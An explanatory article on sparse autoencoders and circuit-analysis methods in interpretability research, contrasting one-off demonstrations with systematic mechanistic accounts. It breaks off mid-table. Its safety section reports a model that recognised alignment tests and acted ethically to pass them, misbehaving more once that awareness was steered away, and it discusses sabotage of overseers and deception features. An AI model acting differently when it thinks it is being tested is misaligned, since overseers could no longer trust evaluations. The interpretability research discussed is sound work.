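# Tests that separate a systematic mechanistic account from a demonstration in sparse autoencoder research

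## Sparse autoencoders and the explanations built from them

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites that activity as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. People can often name an entry, such as "French text" or "legal language", by reading the passages that activate it. SAEs have become a standard tool of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained neural networks produce their outputs.

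*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) was an early application of the method to language models. Other groups soon scaled it up to Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4 (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026). In one well-known result, Anthropic found a dictionary entry for the Golden Gate Bridge inside Claude and amplified it, and the model then brought the bridge into its answers no matter how irrelevant it was (Time, *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries*).

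That result shows that the entry exists and has an effect, but not how much of Claude's computation it explains. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides the reverse engineering of a network into three steps: break it into parts, propose what each part does, and test the proposals. An SAE supplies the parts. The tests mostly involve switching parts off, swapping them or adding them back, so understanding the tests requires some knowledge of what the parts are and what the SAE leaves out.

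### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. An activation is the vector the model computes at one layer for one token. In Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model that SAE researchers often use, each activation has 2,304 numbers.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and a standard transformer layer has two parts. Attention carries information from one token position to another. The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, transforms the vector at each position on its own. Both add their output to a running total, the residual stream:

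h_after = h_before + (attention output) + (MLP output)

Here the MLP's input is the stream after attention has added to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) show in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that when the equation is unrolled over all the layers, the activation at any depth equals the token's starting vector plus everything that earlier components have added. They leave out a rescaling step called normalisation. In an experiment, a researcher can therefore subtract one component's contribution and let the rest of the model run on.

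### Why single neurons looked hard to read

Neurons, the single coordinates of a layer, are the obvious parts to study, but many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several things with no apparent connection. The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* mentions vision models with neurons that fire for unrelated clusters such as poetry and dice. It also reports that when GPT-4 wrote short explanations for the 307,000 neurons in the language model GPT-2, only 5,203 explanations (under 2%) captured more than half of the variation in their neuron's activity.

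The superposition hypothesis offers a reason, which is that a model represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions by giving each concept a direction and letting the directions overlap. *Math for AI safety* (2026) illustrates this with five directions in a plane that form a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so a readout along one picks up about 31% of a neighbour's contribution. This leakage is tolerable if most concepts are absent from any given input, because a readout with a cut-off can then discard the small false signals. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give an extreme case in which two concepts share a single dimension. As the concepts become rarer, a readout that sets negative values to zero recovers both almost perfectly, while the best purely linear readout still misses half of the variation.

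Superposition remains a hypothesis. Shi and colleagues point out that polysemantic neurons also appear when concept directions are perpendicular, with no overlap, but lie at an angle to the neuron axes. Since October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the startup Goodfire has argued that most neurons have one main function, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. SAEs do not strictly depend on the hypothesis being true, because, as Barez and colleagues note, dictionary methods can find interpretable directions even without superposition.

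### How an SAE works

An SAE has an encoder, which turns an activation h into a list of strengths z, and a decoder, which turns z back into an approximation ĥ of the activation:

z = f(W_enc h + b)

ĥ = b_dec + Dz

e = h − ĥ

The matrix W_enc has one row for each dictionary entry, and b shifts the results up or down. The function f sets most of these results to zero. In the simplest case, f is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The matrix D has one column per entry, b_dec is a constant offset, and e is the reconstruction error, the part of the activation that the SAE fails to rebuild.

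From here on, a feature is one dictionary entry, with its direction (its column of D) and its activation pattern (the inputs on which its z is above zero). Some papers call it a latent. Many also use "feature" for the concepts a model is supposed to represent, but using the same word for both assumes that the SAE has found those concepts.

Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to make the following loss small, on average over a large sample of activations:

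L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared length of the error. In the second, ‖z‖₁ adds up the sizes of the feature strengths, and λ sets how heavily they are penalized. Counting the active features would measure sparsity more directly, but the count stays flat under small changes to z, so it provides no useful gradient for training. Researchers also hold each column of D at length one. Otherwise, training could double a column and halve the corresponding feature strength, which would halve that feature's penalty without changing the reconstruction.

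A dictionary of three features for a two-dimensional activation illustrates all this. The feature directions are (1, 0) for "French", (0, 1) for "question" and (−0.6, −0.8) for "code". The encoder rows are the same three vectors, every entry of b is −0.2, b_dec is zero and λ is 0.4. The activation is h = (2.2, 1.2).

After multiplying and shifting, the encoder gives 2.0 for French, 1.0 for question and −2.48 for code. The ReLU sets the negative value to zero, so z = (2, 1, 0). The decoder returns ĥ = (2, 1), and the error is e = (0.2, 0.2). The loss is 0.08 for the error plus 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 for the strengths, or 1.28 in total.

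Strengths of 2.2 and 1.2 would have given a perfect reconstruction, but at a higher loss of 0.4 × 3.4 = 1.36. The loss is therefore lowest when the strengths are slightly too low, an effect known as shrinkage. Newer designs avoid shrinkage, though they still leave some reconstruction error. TopK SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the k largest strengths, JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold for each feature and leave values above it unchanged, and gated SAEs compute whether a feature is on separately from how strong it is.

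Real dictionaries are far larger. For Gemma-2-2B, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with 73,728 features, or 32 per activation dimension, and between 80 and 320 of these features were active at a time. They measured reconstruction by explained variance, which is one minus the mean squared error divided by the variance of the activations. It is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for an SAE that does no better than always predicting the average activation.

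High explained variance is weak evidence that an SAE has found the true components of the activations. Korznikov and colleagues tested this on artificial data with known components. They drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions, built each activation from about 20 of them, and gave four SAE designs the correct dictionary size and sparsity. In the more realistic version, some directions occurred much more often than others. All four designs reached an explained variance of about 0.71, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the true directions, nearly all of them the most frequent ones, and TopK recovered 43%. A rare direction contributes little to the average error, so ignoring it barely raises the training loss. When every direction was equally frequent, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, so failure is not inevitable, but another design, BatchTopK, recovered only 3 of the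 3,200 while explaining about two thirds of the variance.

### Transcoders and circuits

An SAE takes apart an activation at one point in the model and leaves open how the model got from there to the next point. A transcoder fills part of that gap. It has the same encoder and decoder, but its input is what goes into a component, usually an MLP, and its training target is what comes out:

z = f(W_in h_in + b_in), with W_out z + b_out ≈ h_out

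A transcoder approximates an MLP's input-to-output map, so researchers can substitute it for the MLP and follow the computation through its features. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature in one layer can also contribute directly to the MLP outputs of later layers. The difference between a transcoder's output and the MLP's actual output plays the same role as e does for an SAE.

Connecting features across layers gives a circuit. Barez and colleagues define a circuit as a subgraph of the model's computation in which the nodes are components or features, the edges are the flow of information between them, and together they contribute to some behaviour. The induction head is a much-studied example made of attention heads, the parallel units inside an attention layer. When a text has contained "A B C" and reaches "A B" again, this head attends to the token that followed B the first time and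 raises the probability of C.

When the nodes are features, the strength of an edge can be calculated with simple arithmetic. Suppose a feature in a later layer has the encoder row (0.5, 1) and receives the activation from the example above unchanged. Before its own offset and threshold, its input is 0.5 × 2.2 + 1 × 1.2 = 2.3. The French feature contributes 1.0, the question feature another 1.0, and the reconstruction error the remaining 0.3, so about 13% of the input has no named source. Some methods keep this remainder in the diagram. Sparse feature circuits, for instance, have error nodes next to the feature nodes (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*).

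Circuits also differ in how much they are meant to cover. Barez and colleagues distinguish work that looks for the components behind a capability across a dataset of prompts that exercise it from work that traces the model's decision on one input. Attribution graphs, a common way of drawing feature circuits, are of the second kind.

### Interventions

Calculations on edges suggest which parts matter. Researchers test this by changing a part while the model runs and measuring the effect on the output.

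The basic intervention is ablation, which removes the information that a part carries. Zero ablation sets the part's activation to zero, mean ablation sets it to its average over some dataset, and resampling ablation sets it to the value it took on a different input. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) gives a clear example with neurons. In Llama-3.1-8B, six neurons in six layers promote words that begin with a vowel after the article "an". The study measured the effect of removing them by KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of next-token probabilities are the same and grows as they differ more. On randomly sampled prompts with "an", removing the six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99. When the study instead kept those six neurons and four "always on" neurons and removed all the other MLP neurons in the same layers,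 the median divergence was 0.053.

Ablating an SAE feature brings in a complication, because the feature is only one term in an approximation. The tempting procedure is to compute z, change the entry of interest to get z′, and hand the model the decoded vector b_dec + Dz′ in place of h. But this also deletes e. The measured effect then mixes the consequence of changing the feature with the consequence of throwing away whatever the SAE had failed to rebuild. Lamsiyah and colleagues give the remedy, an edit that preserves the error:

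h′ = h + D(z′ − z)

Only the chosen feature's contribution moves, and everything else in the activation stays put, including the part nobody can name.

The toy example shows how large the confusion can be. Suppose that later layers compute the score for the next token "quoi" as three times the first coordinate plus the second, which gives 7.8 for the unedited activation. Suppose also that the question feature has a strength of 1 here, 0.8 on some other prompt, and 0.3 on average over a dataset.

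| Edit | Activation | Score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2.2, 1.2) | 7.8 | 0 |
| Question set to zero, error kept | (2.2, 0.2) | 6.8 | −1.0 |
| Question set to its mean, error kept | (2.2, 0.5) | 7.1 | −0.7 |
| Question resampled, error kept | (2.2, 1.0) | 7.6 | −0.2 |
| No feature changed, error dropped | (2.0, 1.0) | 7.0 | −0.8 |
| Question set to zero, error dropped | (2.0, 0.0) | 6.0 | −1.8 |

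With the bare reconstruction, switching off the question feature seems to lower the score by 1.8 points, but 0.8 of that has nothing to do with questions. The two effects add here because the score is linear. In a real model they pass through many nonlinear layers, so subtracting one may not isolate the other.

The choice of ablation also matters, since the measured effect of the same feature is 1.0, 0.7 or 0.2 points depending on what replaces it. Zero is a natural value for an SAE feature, which is off on most tokens, but less natural for a neuron or an attention head that is always somewhat active. A mean can be a value that the model never produces. A resampled value is one the model did produce on another input, but the result then depends on which input that was. Keeping e does not remove the problem because, as Lamsiyah and colleagues caution, the edited activation may still be unlike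 anything the model normally computes.

Steering is the opposite of ablation. The researcher adds a multiple of a feature's direction to the activation, h′ = h + αd, and looks at what the model writes. The Golden Gate Bridge result is an example. It shows what happens when the direction is unusually strong, which may be quite different from what the feature does at its normal strength.

In patching, researchers run the model on two prompts and copy all or part of an activation from one run into the other. If a piece copied from a prompt about France into one about Italy changes the answer from Rome to Paris, this suggests, but doesn't prove, that the model stores the country there. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss a counterexample by Makelov and colleagues, whose logic can be reproduced with two coordinates. The first coordinate is 1 for France and −1 for Italy, but no later layer uses it.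 The second is zero on all ordinary inputs, but raising it would make later layers favour "Paris". Patching along the diagonal between the two coordinates changes the Italy activation from (−1, 0) to (0, 1). This activates the second coordinate, so the model answers Paris through a route it did not use before the intervention.

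## What a demonstration shows and what a systematic account claims

A successful patch or a striking steering result shows what happened in the cases a researcher tested. Researchers often present it as an explanation of how the model does something in general, which is a different kind of claim and needs different evidence.

### The two logical forms

A demonstration has the form "there is a feature or circuit that does X in these cases". A systematic account has the form "over inputs D, these parts produce behaviour B, with at most this error and this much left out". Write M(x) for the model's output on an input x, and M_A(x) for its output when only the parts named in account A keep working. In symbols, a systematic account is the claim that

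average over D of d(M(x), M_A(x)) ≤ ε, with an unexplained share of at most u

Here d is the distance between the two outputs, which could be KL divergence, or 1 where the model's choice changes and 0 where it doesn't. The unexplained share needs its own measure, such as the fraction of the effect on the output that runs through reconstruction error. An account can have a small error and still leave out a lot, because two omitted parts may shift the output in opposite directions and cancel.

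In an invented example, a model chooses between "is" and "are". A demonstration might show that one feature fires on plural subjects and that switching it off changes "are" to "is" in ten sentences. A systematic account might claim that twelve named features produce the choice of verb in sentences beginning "The [noun] near the [noun]", with nouns from a list of 500. It might also specify that with only those features working, the choice changes in at most 4% of sentences, and that unnamed sources supply at most 20% of the difference in score between the two verbs. If the same test on 200 new sentences from this range changes the choice in 30 of them, that is strong evidence against the account, but the demonstration's result for its ten sentences still stands.

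The evidence for an account also has to come from cases chosen without regard to their results. Suppose 300 randomly drawn sentences all pass. If the true error rate were 1%, this would happen with probability 0.99^300, or about 5%, so the rate is probably below 1%. When n random cases all pass, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 3/n. If a researcher chose the 300 sentences because the feature behaved well on them, their passing puts no limit on the error rate.

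Any demonstration can pass for a perfect account if D, the set of inputs to be explained, is narrowed to the cases already tried. Researchers therefore have to fix D beforehand and describe it without reference to the parts they found. D need not include every input the model can read. A mathematician commenting on Leo Gao's essay *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* wondered whether many small regions of the data might each have a valid explanation while no single explanation covers them all. Such a collection could still be systematic if it had a rule for which explanation applies to which region.

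### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

The best-known demonstration in SAE research is the bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through the model. The bridge feature is number 31,164,353 in the largest, which has 33,554,432 features. They presented it "just to demonstrate that interpretable features exist". They chose it and three other features because the interpretations were straightforward, and they warn that the four are not representative.

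*Scaling Monosemanticity* tries to establish that the Golden Gate Bridge is reliably present in the text when its feature is active, and that changing the feature changes the model's behaviour in a relevant way. For the first claim, Claude 3 Opus rated how well the text matched the proposed description across roughly 1,000 activations. The strong activations all matched well. Weaker ones also occurred on similar bridges, other monuments and tourist attractions. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that most of the time the feature is active, the text has nothing to do with the Golden Gate Bridge.

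Both observations can be true. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 activations are strong and all concern the bridge, while only 190 of the 950 weak ones do. The description is then right for every strong activation but for only 24% of activations overall. Ignoring activations below some cut-off would make the description more accurate, but later layers would still receive them. It is also unclear how many tokens would still have a strongly active feature to describe them.

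| Statement | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|
| Some direction in the middle layer responds most strongly to the bridge | Established |
| It responds across languages and to images | Established for the examples shown |
| Amplifying it makes Claude write about the bridge | Established |
| Whenever it is active, the text concerns the bridge | False for many weak activations |
| Whenever the text concerns the bridge, it is active | Open, since the ratings began from texts that activate it |
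| Claude relies on it at normal strength to answer questions about the bridge | Open, since amplification takes it beyond normal strength |
| It and other named features account for what Claude does with the bridge | Open |

The evidence on languages and images comes from Anthropic's announcement of the work, which mentions discussions of the bridge in Japanese, Chinese and Greek. The response to images is notable because Templeton and colleagues trained the SAEs on text alone.

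Figures for the whole dictionary do not fill the gaps. The SAEs left up to 35% of the variance in the activations unexplained. In the largest SAE, about 65% of the features never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens, and the bridge feature is one of the roughly 12 million that did.

### Usefulness, interpretability and model size

Many demonstrations are useful even though they don't explain how a model works. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss CLaS-Bench, a benchmark for steering a model to answer in a chosen language. A steering direction computed by subtracting average activations scored 84.5, while a version built from SAE features scored 42.3. The two used different layers, so the gap may not be due to the SAE itself. These scores measure control over the output language, and a good score would not explain how the model chooses a language when nobody is steering it. Conversely, a complete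 account of a trivial behaviour could have no practical use.

The distinction between a demonstration and a systematic account also differs from the one between interpretable and faithful results. A feature is interpretable if people can describe it well, and an explanation is faithful if it identifies computations the model uses. A researcher might carefully establish, for a single prompt, that a feature is interpretable and that an explanation based on it is faithful, and the result would still be a demonstration.

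A small model makes a systematic account easier to produce and check, but a study of a small model can still fall short of one. A 2022 study traced how the small model GPT-2 completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". Gao (2025), in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, points out that the resulting circuit contains more than two dozen attention heads and includes no attempt to explain the MLPs.

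### Grading the evidence for a claim

Lamsiyah and colleagues, who reviewed 138 studies of SAEs in language processing up to October 2026, argue that judging what SAEs achieve requires distinguishing four outcomes, none of which guarantees another. Recoverability is whether the SAE finds the true underlying structure, where someone has specified what that is. Semantic interpretability is whether a feature's description makes predictions that would fail if the description were wrong. Mechanistic faithfulness has the sense given above, and behavioural utility is success at a stated task.

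The survey also grades evidence according to the claim it is meant to support:

| Claim | Weak evidence | Moderate evidence | Stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The description of a feature is right | A label based on selected activating examples | Correct predictions on unseen positive and negative examples | Success on hard counterexamples and against similar features |
| Features predict an outcome | Correlation in the training data | Success on held-out data against a relevant baseline | Generalisation and calibration, with equal supervision for rival methods |
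| A feature has a role in the mechanism | Features active together, or behaviour changes without adequate controls | A targeted intervention with the predicted effect | Counterfactual inputs, controls for reconstruction error and tests of other pathways |
| Features can control a task | A few selected successes | Improvement over a baseline, with other capabilities checked | Matched baselines, with tests of robustness, side effects and persistence |

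By these criteria, the published ratings of the bridge feature are better than a label based on selected examples, though they contain no negative cases. The amplification result is weak evidence that the feature plays a role in the mechanism.

An arithmetic example from the survey shows why even a well-targeted intervention gets only a moderate grade. It adds a third coordinate, which carries the real signal, to the patching counterexample of Makelov and colleagues. The first input produces the activation (2, 0, 1), the second produces (0, 0, 0), and the output is the sum of the second and third coordinates. Patching from the first input into the second along the diagonal between the first two coordinates changes the second activation to (1, 1, 0). The output becomes 1, as it was for the first input, even though the patch left the third coordinate unchanged. Patching each coordinate separately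 reveals the mistake, because only the third changes the output.

The grades rank how well researchers have tested a claim in a given setting, but not how wide that setting is, which can matter a great deal. In one of the surveyed studies, the same intervention on sentiment circuits in Gemma-2-2B raised the F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy) on film reviews by 37.19 points with one prompt template and by 2.96 with another. A researcher who reported only the first result would have a true demonstration, but it would be a very poor predictor of the second.

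Only 20 of the 138 studies in the survey have circuits or reasoning as their main topic. Among the studies on general SAE methods, 58 describe features and just 2 trace how features depend on one another. Lamsiyah and colleagues caution that these counts reflect their selection of studies and may not represent the field.

### Five steps from a finding to a mechanism

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, draw on neuroscience, where researchers have spent decades asking what they can infer about mechanisms from recordings and lesions. They begin by warning that every inference depends on the measurement. Activation patching, for instance, can give different results depending on how the researcher corrupts the input. They then describe five steps.

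First, a systematic account treats features as a hypothesis about how the model computes, because an SAE always returns features, whether or not the computation is organised that way. In the prefrontal cortex, scientists could still read task variables from a population of neurons after excluding every neuron that was selective on its own, so the information was not carried only by individually selective neurons.

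The next step is to separate information that is present from information the system uses. A classifier may recover a grammatical property from an activation even though no later layer depends on it. Interventions can help, but they can show that a component is causally relevant without showing what role it has. If researchers briefly silence a certain song region in a zebra finch's brain, the bird's singing breaks down at once, but after a permanent lesion there, the singing recovers. The sudden silencing disrupts downstream circuits, so its effect is a poor measure of what the region itself contributes. Self-repair causes a similar complication in language models, where later components partly compensate for an ablation, to a degree that varies between inputs.

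Once researchers have assigned roles to the parts, they have to work out how the parts depend on one another. Hu and colleagues give the example of a motor area in mice that is present in both hemispheres and whose activity predicts an upcoming movement. Silencing one side disturbed the activity, but it quickly recovered afterwards. When researchers silenced both sides, it did not recover before the waiting period ended. Each side could evidently maintain the movement plan and restore it in the other, which an experiment on one side alone could not have revealed.

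The last step is to check what stays the same across conditions and, if necessary, change the object of study. For example, individual features may differ between independently trained SAEs while the subspaces they occupy are reproducible, in which case the subspace may be the better unit to study.

Research on the bridge feature has completed only part of this sequence. The feature's direction can influence Claude's output, but its normal role and its dependence on other parts are unknown. An explanation that completed all five steps would be much deeper, and the last step would also make it broader. Researchers would still need to measure how often it fails.

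### The argument from safety assurance

Safety gives these standards some urgency. The pseudonymous writer testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, goes back to a 2021 paper by Elhage and colleagues, who hoped that reverse engineering could offer "a more systematic approach" to explaining safety problems and perhaps anticipate those of future models. The argument can be set out in premises:

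1. An assurance such as "this model will not sabotage its overseers" covers every situation the model will meet, including those nobody has tested.
2. Behavioural tests alone cannot establish this, because they sample few situations and the model may behave differently when it recognises a test.
3. Evidence from inside the model must therefore show that nothing in it would produce the sabotage.
4. A demonstration can show that a mechanism is present, but not that every other route to the behaviour is absent.
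5. A systematic account limits how much its authors have missed.

Assurance therefore needs systematic accounts.

An example from *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) supports the second premise. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a misalignment rate of 0% on Anthropic's existing alignment tests. The model had become better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for awareness of being evaluated, the rate rose to about 8%.

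The fourth premise is nearly a point of logic, and a caution from Templeton and colleagues strengthens it. They found features related to deception, but they stress that knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different. Finding such a feature therefore establishes little about how the model behaves, and failing to find one would establish even less.

The fifth premise is the weakest. An account with an error rate of 1% can be wrong on 10,000 of a million inputs, and a catastrophic action might occur on only one of them. By the 3/n rule, even showing that the error rate is below one in a million would take about 3 million random cases with no errors. Those cases would also have to resemble deployment, which is difficult to ensure if the model recognises tests. A systematic account, as defined here, is therefore more informative than a demonstration, but a guarantee would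 also need a limit on the worst case. *What is the alignment macro-strategy into which pragmatic interpretability fits?* describes the kind of guarantee some people hope for: "we can be sure that this AI is honestly reporting its beliefs".

A commenter on Gao's essay considers that goal unattainable, arguing that models absorb more of the world's detail than a person can hold in mind, and that a perfect answer to even one question would require showing that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model overturns it. The commenter was once more hopeful about answers that fall short of proof, but came to think that self-repair makes those difficult in practice too.

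### Good examples and partial understanding

One reply to the argument is that a young science has to start with good examples. Researchers cannot state a range and an error rate before they know what kinds of parts exist, and isolated findings can be useful early on. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* lists several that were, including the discovery of induction heads, which led to better designs for state space models, an alternative to transformers.

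Neuroscience partly supports this reply. Finding cells that responded to faces was a real discovery, and it prompted decades of better questions. But according to Hu and colleagues, progress came from asking what such cells contributed to a larger computation, and interpretability researchers later followed the same course with image models. They found units that responded to recognisable objects, then learned that a unit's selectivity was a poor guide to its importance for the task.

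A single example can also mislead a field. In 2019 Nick Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in the image model InceptionV1 in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. It became standard evidence for superposition. In the 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata calls this a misreading, on the grounds that nothing later in the network uses the combination. Cammarata never saw another such circuit and knows of no published one. If that is right, the example was enough to start a research programme but did not show that the phenomenon was common.

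The other reply is that partial understanding is often enough. This is the central claim of Nanda and colleagues, who announced on 1 December 2025 that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had turned away from complete reverse engineering. They propose judging interpretability by tasks that stand in for a real safety goal, and their leading example is the Sonnet 4.5 case. The researchers in that case understood the model very incompletely, and SAEs did not beat their best steering vector, which came from a single pair of contrasting prompts.

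Their doubts about accounts with error rates come from experience. The team spent much of 2024 on SAEs and improved the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity, but did not know what a lower error would allow anyone to do. They learned more from testing SAEs on tasks. For instance, they had expected classifiers built on a few SAE features to hold up better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. They also see no sign that the remaining approximation error will disappear. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Neel Nanda for the podcast *80,000 Hours*, reports that Nanda thinks the most ambitious version of the field is probably dead.

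The Sonnet 4.5 case is less favourable to the pragmatic side on assurance. The steering only partly removed the model's awareness of being tested, so the 8% figure is not an upper bound on misbehaviour outside tests. It did show that the 0% figure was misleading, which was urgent and valuable to know.

Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI but was writing in a personal capacity, gives two reasons to keep aiming for full understanding. Full understanding can separate hypotheses that look the same from outside, such as whether or not a model is scheming, and knowledge of why a safety method works is more likely to carry over to future models. Gao also thinks progress is measurable. In models that OpenAI trained to have few connections, half a dozen attention channels and neurons can explain behaviours about as complex as the one in the 2022 study, whose circuit has more than 1,500 attention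 channels. The comparison is imperfect because these models, unlike GPT-2, were built to be easy to read. But Gao also writes that every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strongest available metrics.

Cammarata is even more hopeful, and thinks researchers can study a network's own neurons without an SAE. But the two camps disagree more about where to put effort than about present results. Nanda and colleagues agree that making falsifiable predictions about a mechanism is a good task, and do not rule out that ambitious work could eventually succeed. Gao does not claim that any current explanation is complete.

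Anthropic has since moved towards the pragmatic side. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) says that its interpretability team had historically focused on fully understanding models by decomposing them into interpretable components. Over the past year, the team's priorities had shifted towards work likely to help safety within about 18 months, and towards research on model cognition at other levels of abstraction. Lindsey mainly cites urgency, because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output may catch fewer problems, and because real incidents of misbehaviour need investigating.

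Different tasks call for different kinds of claim. An investigator who wants to know why a model took one harmful action needs a well-tested explanation of that case. Someone deploying a monitor for unspoken misbehaviour needs a measured miss rate on the traffic it will check, which can be obtained without any account of how the model computes.

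## Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), a study of how GPT-2 completes sentences about Mary and John, proposed three tests that many circuit studies use. A circuit is faithful if it performs the task about as well as the whole model, complete if it contains everything the model uses for the task, and minimal if it contains nothing irrelevant.

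### The indirect object circuit

The task is to finish "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the indirect object. Wang and colleagues generated such sentences from 15 templates and measured how much higher GPT-2 small's logit (a token's raw score before conversion to a probability) was for the right name than for the other name. The difference averaged 3.56, and a difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the other. The right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

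The circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some of them detect that "John" has appeared twice. Others carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it steers the "name mover" heads away from "John". The name movers then copy the remaining name to the output. Two "negative" name movers make the right answer less likely, possibly as a hedge against confident mistakes.

To switch off a head, the researchers replaced its output with its average over sentences from the same template that contain three unrelated names. This removes the information about which name is repeated but keeps the grammar. F(C) is the average logit difference with every head outside circuit C switched off, F(M) is the intact model's, and C∖K is the circuit without a set K of its parts. The criteria are:

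- Faithfulness: |F(M) − F(C)| is small.
- Completeness: |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| is small for every subset K of C.
- Minimality: for every part v of C, there is a set K of other parts such that |F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)| is large.

On faithfulness the circuit did well. The gap between F(M) and F(C) was 0.46, so the circuit achieved 87% of the model's logit difference.

Completeness became a separate criterion because Wang and colleagues unexpectedly found that switching off all the name movers at once reduced the logit difference by only 5%. Other heads took over the copying, so the circuit was expanded to include eight of these backup heads. A simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, so a test of faithfulness alone would favour that circuit.

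A full check of completeness is impractical because 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. The researchers tried random subsets, whole classes of heads, and a greedy search that built up K one head at a time to maximize the mismatch. The random subsets and classes produced small mismatches for the 26-head circuit and much larger ones for the simpler circuit. But the 26-head circuit, the best-known circuit in a language model, failed the greedy search, which was the strictest version of the test. The search found mismatches of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the original logit difference, and mismatches of about the same size in the simpler circuit. The sets it found usually mixed heads from several classes and had no clear interpretation.

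On minimality, every head had some K for which removing the head changed the score by at least 1% of the original logit difference. The criterion doesn't specify a threshold, and 1% is a low one.

### Sparse feature circuits

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, adapted these tests to SAEs. The nodes of their circuits are SAE features, together with the reconstruction errors of the SAEs. Their main test case was subject-verb agreement. After "The secretaries near the cars", for instance, the model has to choose "have" over "has". They measured m(C), the average difference in log-probability between the two verb forms with every node outside C set to its mean, and normalised it:

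faithfulness(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here ∅ is the empty circuit, with every node ablated. If the difference is 5 in the full model, 1 with everything ablated and 4 in the circuit, the faithfulness is 3/4. Subtracting the 1 removes credit for the part of the difference that requires no information about the particular sentence.

To test completeness, they removed the whole circuit and computed the same score for its complement, M∖C, which replaces millions of comparisons with one. The ideal score is 0.

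On held-out sentences, feature circuits of about 100 nodes in Pythia-70M, a small research model, and about 500 in Gemma-2-2B reproduced most of each model's performance. Neuron circuits needed about 1,500 and 50,000 nodes, respectively, to reproduce half of it. The feature circuits also did well on completeness, because ablating a few of their nodes eliminated the model's performance, even with all the SAE errors left in place.

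However, the faithfulness scores depend heavily on error nodes. An error node counts as one node, but it is a whole vector (2,304 numbers in Gemma-2-2B's residual stream) and has no description. When Marks and colleagues removed the residual-stream error nodes, the model's performance fell severely, and adding more features could not fully restore it. Removing the error nodes of attention layers and MLPs did less harm. *RelP* (2025), which selected the nodes with a different method, found the same pattern.

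The evaluation also skipped the first third of each circuit. Early features tend to respond to particular words, and the test sentences did not contain the same words as the sentences used to find the circuit. The scores therefore don't measure how well the circuit explains the early layers.

The circuits that people read and described explain much less. For agreement across a relative clause ("The girls that the teacher sees have"), Marks and colleagues chose circuits small enough to annotate, with 86 nodes in Pythia and 223 in Gemma. The features suggest a sensible algorithm in which the model detects whether the subject is plural, carries that information past the clause and promotes the matching verb. But each circuit has a faithfulness of only 0.21, so about four fifths of the effect depends on nodes outside the circuit.

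*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) later found that about 200 MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B give nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness on the same benchmark. Earlier comparisons with SAE features had treated the coordinates of an MLP's output as its neurons. Using the neurons inside the MLP, before its last matrix mixes them together, made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better method for selecting neurons closed the remaining gap with SAEs. These circuits need no error nodes, because neurons leave no reconstruction error. A small, faithful circuit is therefore not special evidence for SAE features, since neurons can produce one too.

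Normalised faithfulness can also exceed its ideal value of 1. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) applied the measure to circuits for temporarily ambiguous sentences. One circuit in Gemma scored 0.07. Another, in Pythia-70M, scored 3.48, a large error, since its logit difference was more than three times the model's. A circuit can overshoot in this way if it leaves out components that oppose the answer, as the negative name movers do.

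### When completeness tests disagree

A circuit can pass the completeness test of Marks and colleagues but fail that of Wang and colleagues. This can happen in a hypothetical model with three parts, where ablating a part turns it off. Part A adds 3 to the score and part B adds 1. Part D adds 3, but only when A is off and B is on.

The intact model scores 3 + 1 + 0 = 4. The proposed circuit, {A, B}, also scores 4, so its faithfulness is 1. The complement contains only D. Although A is off, B is off too, so D adds nothing. The complement therefore scores 0, and the circuit passes both tests.

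| Parts removed (K) | Circuit without K | Model without K | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 0 |
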